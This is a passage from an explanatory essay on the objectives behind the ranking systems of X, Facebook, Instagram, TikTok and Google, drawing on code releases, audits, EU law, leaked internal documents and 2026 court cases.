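Li and Gao argue that the formula's form matters more than its weights. In a weighted sum, enough likes can always make up for a lack of replies, a property they call "engagement fungibility". They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and compared how widely posts linking to more credible websites spread with how widely posts linking to less credible ones did. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement with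 low-credibility posts and 46 percent with high-credibility ones.

In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to credible ones, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held posts back unless they were likely to draw enough replies or quotes did reduce it, with no loss of total engagement. The result depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones, and treating replies as "thoughtful" engagement overstates the quality of replies on X. But if Li and Gao are right, X could change its weights repeatedly without much effect on which kinds of posts do well.

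### Rules outside the formula

When X published a rewritten version of its code in January 2026, it said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". But the August code contains several rules that somebody must have set by hand. The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, by 0.75. To keep one author from filling the feed, it also cuts the score of that author's second post to 62.5 percent, the third to about 44 percent, and later ones toward a floor of 25 percent.

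Another rule fits X's mission of giving everyone "the power to create and share ideas and information". The system can lift a post to around fifteenth place in a stranger's feed if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions. A purely commercial company might do the same, because people tend to stop posting when they get no audience. Still, this is one of the few parts of any published ranking system that a reader might have predicted from the company's mission.

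X has kept adjusting the numbers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help, puts the follower limit for this rule at 50,000. It also lists five successive weights for a predicted "not interested": −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each strengthened the penalty by exactly 10 percent, which looks more like manual adjustment than a value learned by a model.

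Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a larger penalty doesn't always have a stronger effect. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. The penalty rose relative to the weight on a copied link, which stayed at 20. Nobody could have predicted either shift from X's purpose statement, which did not change.

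The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published weights to manipulate the system, and Hutchinson's summary of the August weights was explicitly a guide to posting strategy. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no ranking credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks the rule is in effect but can't confirm it, because X has not published the last switch that controls it. X evidently wants replies that people would have written without prompting, which its original reply term could not separate from other replies.

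### An audit of the 2025 code

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, published an audit of the version of the code that X released in September 2025. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms. Only one of them inspected source code directly, and it looked at news apps.

X's repository had about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer used X's public statements to decide which components to look for, then started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They call this a "backwards walk". They also checked that the system building the feed could reach each piece of code, because companies often leave old code in place. When a decision depended on something X had not released, they recorded a dead end. They then sorted the components into four tiers.

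| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II | The logic, but not the settings in use | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III | A call to an outside service or model, but not how that service works | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways into the feed |

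Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code X released in 2025. The missing pieces included the main ranking model, the instructions given to Grok and the live values of 30 ranking weights, which all defaulted to zero in the public code. An outsider could list the actions that X predicted but couldn't tell which ones it rewarded. X has since published weights in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study, so that finding does not apply to the August 2026 release.

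The check for unreachable code was important because the release also contained 36 references to settings that X no longer defined, including 17 engagement weights from 2023. These references were left over from pipelines that no longer ran. Without the check, someone searching the code for a suspicious rule could easily have reported one of them as current.

The audit also found commercial rules. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. The multipliers make sense as a way to sell subscriptions, but they don't obviously serve the goal of letting people express themselves "without barriers." By 2025 they were gone or inactive. The system still passed an author's paid status to the ranking model, but the code doesn't show whether the model used it to raise or lower a post's score.

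Reading code can't show which features were active or how often they affected rankings. For example, Grok's labels included one for a post's political leaning, which X used only for metrics, according to a comment in the code. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted the comment, but services outside the release could have read the same label.

### What X still withholds

X's releases have differed a good deal in what they leave out. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that the 2023 code lacked key settings, the trained model and the data; the weights appeared in the README instead. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk pledged in January 2026 to publish the code and to do so again every four weeks. That month's release gave less detail about the weights than Twitter had given three years earlier.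 In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, computer scientist John Thickstun complained that X was moving more of the decisions into neural networks that even its own engineers might not understand.

The August release restored the weights and made the repository 10 to 15 times larger. X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders could run the ranker. But an anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing*, lists much that X withheld, including the trained parameters of the live ranking model, the prompts for the system that labels posts, the advertising auction and several cutoffs for the severity of violations. Without the live parameters, the published code can produce different predictions from X's.

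Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is what X runs. Commenters on Slashdot raised this objection within days, and Bekavac and Mayer make the same point about code releases in general. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check it against the running system. This outside check would answer the objection if the reviewers could see the live settings as well as the code.

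X wanted users to be able to check whether it was holding back their posts, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). Users who post at least ten times a month can download a file showing any labels X has applied to their account or posts. The file may help someone who suspects X is hiding their posts, but it doesn't show how the ranker scored those posts.

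I would still treat the published weights as good evidence about X's ranking formula. To publish a false set, X would have to keep hundreds of files consistent over time, and any engineer at the company could expose it. A more likely problem is that the code is real but incomplete, and a few unpublished settings change what it does.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. This is the closest the act comes to requiring platforms to disclose ranking weights, but they don't have to publish the numbers.

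Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, elections or public health. The act lists recommender design as a factor in those risks. Under Article 37, these platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and gives approved researchers access to the non-public data they need to study these risks.

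A platform could meet its duties under Articles 27, 34 and 35 without naming its company metric. Article 40 is more promising for finding a platform's objective. Bekavac and Mayer list their dead ends as things for researchers to request, including the live settings and, for some features, the history of experiments. The act doesn't mention source code, but the data-access rule doesn't exclude it. A record of which experiments X shipped and which it dropped would probably reveal more about its objective than the code does.

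### What platforms disclose

Meta's published descriptions of Instagram's ranking state the objective, "value for you", and list many of the predictions the system uses, but they don't disclose how much weight each prediction gets.

In 2020, TikTok told users that finishing a longer video was a strong sign of interest and would count for more than a weak sign, such as the viewer and creator being in the same country. Nobody could have predicted from TikTok's mission that finishing a video would matter, but anyone who knew that TikTok was a short-video app would have listed it among the most likely signals.

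X has published its ranking weights, but its official disclosures have lagged behind its code. Bekavac and Mayer chose the 2025 repository partly because X's help pages and transparency materials still referred to it, even though X had published a rewritten system in January 2026. Someone who followed those pages to the 2025 repository would have found 30 weights set to zero.

In these disclosures, none of the three companies names the metric it uses to decide whether to ship a change. Researchers have also found some disclosures to be wrong when they tested them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the reasons TikTok gave for showing individual videos. For 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never left a comment, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

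### What the yearly audits check

The audits should catch errors like that. Solarova and colleagues, writing in January 2026, examined four reports from the first round in 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers looked at how the auditors tested compliance with rules on users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data.

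The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, in which an auditor mostly checks that a control exists and works on the day of the inspection. This suits a payroll system better than a recommender that keeps learning from new data. At YouTube, the auditors changed the recommendation settings and reported that the recommendations changed, but not by how much. At Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that users could find and change the settings, and the two reports were nearly identical even though the platforms differ.

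KPMG was more candid about TikTok, writing that it couldn't determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the period because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders. TikTok received a negative conclusion on points like this, while the other platforms passed with evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no better. This gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason not to look too hard for the limits of their own evidence.

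The study covers only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more technical work. Solarova and colleagues also favor a particular remedy, in which auditors imitate users and record what the system shows them. Even a perfect audit of these rules would not examine the system's objective, because an auditor can verify that a switch turns off personalization without checking what the personalized feed maximizes.

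### Fines and open cases

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the act. It objected to X's public archive of advertisements, the obstacles X put in the way of researchers seeking data, and the design of the paid checkmark, which looks like a sign of verified identity. None of the breaches concerned ranking, but the one on researcher access is the most relevant here because X was voluntarily publishing code while failing to provide data that the law required.

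In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok and extended an existing case to cover the recommender on X, including X's switch to one based on Grok.

The Commission's cases on addictive design come closer to addressing what a feed is built to do. It opened proceedings that cover addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Facebook and Instagram in May 2024. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. TikTok can contest the evidence or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

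The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A regulator concerned about compulsion may want people to open the app less often, which would conflict with a company's goal of raising daily use. The Commission could make this case without proving what TikTok's engineers were told to maximize. Plaintiffs in US trials have used companies' internal documents to pursue that question.

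## Internal documents about social media feeds

Companies seldom publish the results of launch tests or the metric their executives most want to raise, but employees write about both in memos, slides and emails. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of this material to US regulators and to the Wall Street Journal, which based its "Facebook Files" series on it. Lawsuits have since forced Meta, Facebook's parent company, and its competitors to hand over many more documents.

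### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". The News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but he expected that time to be more valuable. Seven months earlier, Facebook had adopted a mission about building community, and someone who took it seriously could have predicted the direction of the change.

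Facebook turned its goal of "meaningful social interactions" into a score, which employees called MSI. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported the point values used in the score in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without added text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

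Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the points to judge whether the change was working, and its formula ranked posts higher if they were likely to earn points.

Before any adjustment, four significant comments are worth 120 points and a hundred likes are worth 100. The comments earn the same 120 points whether four people are congratulating someone on a new baby or insulting each other about an election. A reader might have guessed from the mission that interactions between friends would count for more, but could not have guessed the ratio of 30 to 1.

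Facebook's researchers soon noticed side effects, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new algorithm. This is the party's own explanation, so it may be partly an excuse, but Facebook's staff took the complaints seriously enough to write them up.

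The most informative document describes a launch decision from April 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg, including one to stop boosting posts that a model predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook made this change for posts about politics and health. By Stepanov's account, Zuckerberg didn't want to apply it broadly, and Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had begun two years earlier as a proxy for something like the mission, but Facebook was now using it as a constraint on a change meant to reduce harm.

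### The time Facebook gave up

Facebook's best defense is that it knowingly reduced the time people spent on it. In late January 2018, the company told investors that it had cut this time by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 percent, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the cut came to around two minutes each per day. In October 2021, after Haugen's disclosures, Zuckerberg pointed to this episode and asked whether a company that put profits over people would have done it. He also argued that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

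The cut is good evidence that Facebook was not simply maximizing time spent. It is weaker evidence about MSI, because most of the reported fall came before the new goal took effect. The internal documents suggest another motive. Likes, comments and reshares had been declining during 2017, according to Hagey and Horwitz, and employees worried that people who only watched passively would eventually stop coming. To keep people returning, Facebook might well have given up two minutes of video for more comments from friends. As with YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, either concern for users or concern for retention could have led to the decision.

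### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, and from 2017 its ranking formula gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported the consequences in the Washington Post in October 2021, using Haugen's documents. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

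The reaction counts don't support the common reading of this story, that anger drove Facebook's feed. In a 2020 document, employees counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would contribute about 2 billion points and the loves 55 billion, so anger would supply less than 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. Angry reactions could still matter a great deal for the minority of posts where they were concentrated, and political posts were often among them.

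Facebook's engineers probably chose the original weight because tapping an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so they treated it as a stronger sign of interest without asking what kind of interest it was. The three-year delay in removing the weight is harder to excuse, since its removal did not measurably reduce activity. A reader of Facebook's mission of bringing people closer together would have expected a weight of zero or less from the start.

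### TikTok's formula

In December 2021 Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on a document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written to explain the recommender to nontechnical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. It contains a simplified ranking formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability of a like, a comment or a play, and each V is a weight, as in the formulas from Instagram and X. E(playtime) is an expected amount of time, so it can be much larger than 1. The engineers noted that the real formula was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

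The document omits the values of V, so we can't determine from the formula alone whether likes or watch time count for more in TikTok's ranking. Suppose 4 percent of viewers like a video and the average viewer watches for 15 seconds. The two terms contribute equally only if a like is worth 375 seconds of viewing. With any smaller weight on likes, playtime counts for more. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who reviewed the document for Smith, concluded that watch time was key and that the system tried to get people addicted. His claim about watch time is plausible, but his claim about addiction is an interpretation that the formula can't confirm.

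The text around the formula is more useful than the formula. TikTok's engineers wrote that their "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and that they pursued it through retention and time spent. The document therefore includes both a ranking formula and a company metric, which the published papers almost never do. It also supports Cunningham's view that retention is a higher-level goal than engagement.

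The engineers justified even variety by its effect on total viewing time, though viewers might like it for other reasons. They warned that someone who keeps seeing the same kind of video will get bored and close the app. They did list value to creators among the system's aims, which a reader could have predicted from TikTok's promise to "inspire creativity". I don't think anyone could have predicted from "bring joy" that TikTok would focus on daily active users, whereas someone who knew only that it was a free app with ads would have guessed this almost immediately.

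A later leak shows how TikTok evaluated a tool intended to reduce use. In October 2024, Kentucky officials filed a complaint with redactions that readers could remove, and NPR reported the hidden passages. The tool prompted teenagers about their screen time, and in a test their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and the company measured success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

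### Minutes at Instagram

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old who alleged that Meta and Google had deliberately designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Zuckerberg testified on February 18, and Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked him about his earlier statement to Congress. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) quotes it: "I don't give our Instagram team goals around increasing the amount of time".

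Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg named a 12 percent increase in time spent as a goal for 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*. He also showed a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that the milestones projected a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

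Zuckerberg answered that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had dropped them in favor of "utility and value". He said the milestones were not goals: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." Lee (2026) reports in *'That's not what we're trying to do'* that in an earlier deposition, recorded for a separate case in New Mexico, Zuckerberg conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that Meta had shifted its focus to other metrics at some point in 2017.

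Given those dates, the 2015 email doesn't contradict his testimony to Congress, which was about the present. It is harder to tell whether the milestones were forecasts or targets. A rise from 40 minutes to 46 is 15 percent over three years, or a little under 5 percent a year, which is modest enough to be a forecast. But a forecast works as a target if managers judge a team against it, or if the team changes the product when it misses the number. It is unclear from press accounts of the trial whether either happened.

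In a document more awkward for Meta, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent, and that Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised time spent to record highs. Reels launched in 2020, so Mosseri was writing well after the date Zuckerberg gave. Zuckerberg's statement to Congress can still be literally true, because he described the goals he gave the team and Mosseri described his own. But Mosseri's goal is probably the better guide to what Instagram's software was built to increase, because he runs Instagram.

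Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for value, on the assumption that people use a thing more when they find it useful, according to the Daily Journal. Lanier asked whether people also do things more when they are addicted. Zuckerberg conceded that they might, but didn't think this was such a case. If Meta measures value by how much people use Instagram, it can't distinguish value from compulsion without another measure, such as surveys about regret.

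Zuckerberg was talking about the goals Meta sets for its teams. Even after Meta drops a goal for time spent, a model can keep predicting how long someone will look at a post, and the ranking formula can keep rewarding longer predicted times. Meta's public description of the Instagram feed still lists time spent among the signals it uses to predict what people will enjoy.

### Why sessions differ from minutes

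Tennessee also took Meta to trial in 2026. According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that the company aimed to increase the number of teenagers' "sessions", not their time in the app, though he admitted that time had been rising too. A session is usually one continuous visit. Software generally counts a new one when somebody returns after a set period of inactivity, so the total depends partly on how long that period is.

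Minutes per day equal sessions per day times minutes per session. The figures below are invented, except for the totals of 40 and 46, which match the milestones.

| Version of the app | Sessions per day | Minutes per session | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| More autoplay | 8 | 5.5 | 44 |
| More notifications | 10 | 3.9 | 39 |
| Better posts from friends | 9.2 | 5 | 46 |

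A team with a goal for minutes would ship the extra autoplay and reject the extra notifications, while a team with a goal for sessions would ship the notifications and see no benefit from the autoplay. Both would ship the better posts from friends, and the team that counted only sessions would reach 46 minutes without aiming for it. The data scientist's testimony is therefore compatible with the milestones and with Zuckerberg's description of them as something Meta expected to see.

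Sessions also enter the system at a different stage. A model can learn how many seconds somebody watched a video because the result arrives at once. The next session might start six hours later, after the person has seen eighty posts and received two notifications, so it's very hard to work out how much each post contributed. It's easier to keep likes, comments and viewing time as training labels and tune the weights on live traffic, as Meta does for Explore, with sessions as the goal metric.

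A goal for sessions is close to a goal for retention, but sessions have more room to grow. Someone who opens Instagram every day already counts fully toward daily active users but can still go from eight sessions to ten. This may be why a company would count sessions for teenagers, many of whom already come every day, though the data scientist may have had other reasons.

It is unclear whether parents should prefer the goal Instagram admits to. Long sessions can keep a teenager up at night, but frequent ones interrupt other activities, and the European Commission treated how often people open TikTok as a possible sign of compulsive use. Meta's mission of human connection gives no reason to choose either measure over the other.

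### What juries and judges decided

A Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame for social media addiction in young users, and Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A jury could find Meta responsible for harm without deciding whether a milestone is a goal or what the ranking formula rewards.

A jury heard New Mexico's claims against Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act from February 2 to March 24, and a judge heard its public nuisance claim in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jury also found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's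 mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He called its platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that he also found Meta's use of endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to be intentional. Of all the rulings in these cases, this comes closest to a finding about what the software is for. The judge based this conclusion about design on evidence that both sides could contest, so it deserves more weight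 than a lawyer's reading of an email, but it doesn't identify the metric Instagram was raising.

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month but set no deadline, and the company said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. He did not order changes to the algorithms, because of possible conflicts with the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

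Tennessee alleged that Meta had hidden its own research findings about harm to teenagers. "The warning never came," the state's attorney general told the jury (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects Meta's profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). If so, Meta's safety work can't show whether the company would put teenagers' welfare first when doing so costs money. The case ended in a settlement (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*).

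### The August 2026 settlement

A larger trial, in a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland on August 18. The judge entered a settlement with Meta on August 26, and it covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so the settlement contains no finding about its ranking systems.

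PPC Land calculates in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) that Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. The amount depends largely on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions.

Several terms directly limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps combined, and can't use most of either app between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen the daily limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward it. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes in a day and show them a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. If all three competitors accept matching rules, the limit tightens to an hour per app, still with a combined maximum of two hours.

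The two-hour limit is far above the average of 46 minutes in Instagram's milestones. That average covers users of all ages, and teenagers may well spend longer, but the limit will mostly affect heavy users. Kaley's lawyer said her highest recorded use of Instagram was 16 hours in one day. A limit on minutes also does little to interfere with a goal for the number of sessions, since a teenager can open the apps 24 times for five minutes each without exceeding it.

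The rules on notifications are more likely to reduce sessions. Meta must turn off most push notifications for teenagers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and mute them from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, apart from those about messages and security. On a school day, that leaves eight hours when Instagram can freely send notifications to bring teenagers back.

One term affects ranking itself by requiring Meta, within four months, to let teenagers choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Meta must offer this choice to new teen accounts and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that parents can make this feed the default for their children. A chronological feed doesn't use predicted actions or weights, so for teenagers who choose it, the ranking doesn't maximize anything.

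For everyone else, the ranked feed stays as it is. The settlement's terms regulate how long teenagers can use the feed and how Meta can prompt them to return, but don't change what the models predict or remove infinite scroll. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, complained that the settlement leaves in place "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

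An independent auditor will have more access to Meta's systems, raw data and internal communications than any outside researcher has had. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the terms, and Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute as saying that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The public may therefore never learn whether Instagram's sessions fell.

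### Who chooses the documents

Almost all of this evidence became public because someone wanted to damage the company. A plaintiff's lawyer who reads a hundred launch decisions and finds three in which the company put engagement ahead of safety will show the jury those three, and nobody outside the case can tell whether they were typical.

Internal documents also easily lose their context. On the last day before the Oakland settlement, lawyers for the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck that he had co-written about responding to regulation. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it, according to the Daily Journal article *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The quoted line alone doesn't establish whether it was company policy, a description of what companies in general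 do, or a bad joke.

Meta can also shape the record, because it produces the data. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to supply updated figures for the time people spend on Instagram and Facebook. State attorneys general had alleged that Meta skewed the earlier figures downward.

A document is much harder to dismiss when it records a change that the company shipped or refused and the metric that decided it. Stepanov's account of the MSI tradeoff and the record of the angry reaction's weight being removed are both examples. An executive's stretch goal is weaker evidence because it may be one person's ambition, and an email from 2015 may describe a policy the company later abandoned.

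Meta's lawyers also presented documents, including a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, that he wanted to ensure "technology improves people's wellbeing", as Duffy and colleagues report. The email suggests that he uses the mission's language in private as well as in public, and he may well mean it, but it contains no target. Better evidence to set against the milestones would be a record of Instagram shipping a change that people valued even though it reduced teenagers' sessions, much as Facebook gave up 50 million hours of viewing a day in 2017.

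## Court records and leaks about search, shopping and advertising

Google's founders predicted a conflict between advertising and good search results before their company sold any ads. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

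One of the Google prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page thought that a search engine selling phone ads would have trouble justifying this result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine failed to return an airline's homepage when users searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had placed an expensive ad on that query. A search engine could also add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies, and outsiders would find this bias very hard to detect.

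The warning was based on the business model. Google's mission of making information "universally accessible and useful" suggests the opposite, since a study of distracted driving is useful to someone buying a phone. Records from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* suggest that each prediction is roughly right about a different part of the results page. Google ranks unpaid results and ads with separate systems that have different objectives.

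The Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. Witnesses explained under oath how Google ranks pages, and his opinion describes the ranking in some detail, though he didn't have to decide whether Google ranks pages well. His findings deserve more weight than the allegations against Amazon, which no court has tested at trial, or the Meta documents that Reuters reported in 2025, which a journalist selected.

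### How Google ranks unpaid results

Google combines the grades from its thousands of paid raters into an "information satisfaction" score, which engineers use to judge proposed changes and to fine-tune some of the ranking models. This is about as close as any large platform comes to measuring its stated mission, because people judge whether a page is useful, although they have to guess what the searcher wanted.

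Google also uses a system called Navboost, which keeps 13 months of data on which results people clicked for each query and promotes the results that satisfied earlier searchers. The court found that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

A click means something slightly different in Navboost than in a feed. Internal Google documentation that leaked in May 2024 lists separate fields for good clicks, bad clicks and the "last longest" click, apparently the last result the searcher stayed on. If someone opens a page, comes straight back and tries another, a feed could count two successes, while a search engine can count the first click as a failure. Google warned against drawing conclusions from documents that might be outdated or incomplete, and the list of fields doesn't show how much weight each one has or whether Google still uses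 it.

Before launching a change, engineers compare the raters' scores with and without it and try it on a small share of live searches. Senior staff then decide whether to launch it. Anyone who knew that Google ran a search engine would have expected it to test for relevance, so knowing its mission helps only a little in predicting this.

The opinion also describes a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Judge Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with serious competitors would expect to lose customers. The study also suggests a more flattering view of Google's objectives, because if better results bring in little extra money, a desire for short-term revenue can't explain why Google keeps paying to improve them.

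### The search team and the revenue target

In February 2019, Google's search revenue was falling short of its forecasts, and the company declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) describes a firewall that Google maintains between its ads and search teams so that search engineers can work without pressure from colleagues whose goal is revenue. According to an email that the Department of Justice published as an exhibit, the emergency would end once revenue had matched the forecast for at least a week and the team was on track to meet its launch targets for revenue.

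Emails from early that month, released as Ben Gomes's *Re: Getting ridiculous* (2023), record how the search team responded. Gomes ran search, and Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur worked with him. Finance staff had asked for a few million more daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Thakur refused to commit to the number. He wrote that the ads team could tune a model to change the revenue per thousand searches, but he had no similar way to change daily users. He called daily users a "tracking metric" and said that growth projects tried to improve the user's experience and raised other metrics that correlate with it.

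Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue equals price times quantity. The ads team controlled the price of each widget and wanted the search team to work as hard on quantity as it did on price. Fox thought the teams disagreed because "our objective function isn't revenue (or even queries)". He preferred the search team's approach. He thought the ads team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches.

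An executive writing privately to two close colleagues has little reason to flatter the company, so this is better evidence than a blog post. But the same emails mention a company goal of increasing commercial queries by 2 percent in 2019. In *Dischler Testimony* (2023), a transcript published by The Capitol Forum, Jerry Dischler, who ran the ads business, confirmed that Google wants more commercial queries and had set up Project Mercury to get them. He said commercial queries are typically the ones an advertiser will pay for. So Google was trying to raise the number of searches even if, as Fox wrote, the search team wasn't optimizing for it.

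Thakur explained why the two aims conflict by comparing search to a shopping mall. His team wanted people to visit the mall often but also to finish each errand quickly, which takes fewer searches. For example, a shopper who makes eight trips a month and needs five searches on each does 40 searches. If better results cut that to four searches a trip, she has to make ten trips a month to reach 40 again. Thakur expected people to make the extra trips in the long run, but the ads team had a quarterly target.

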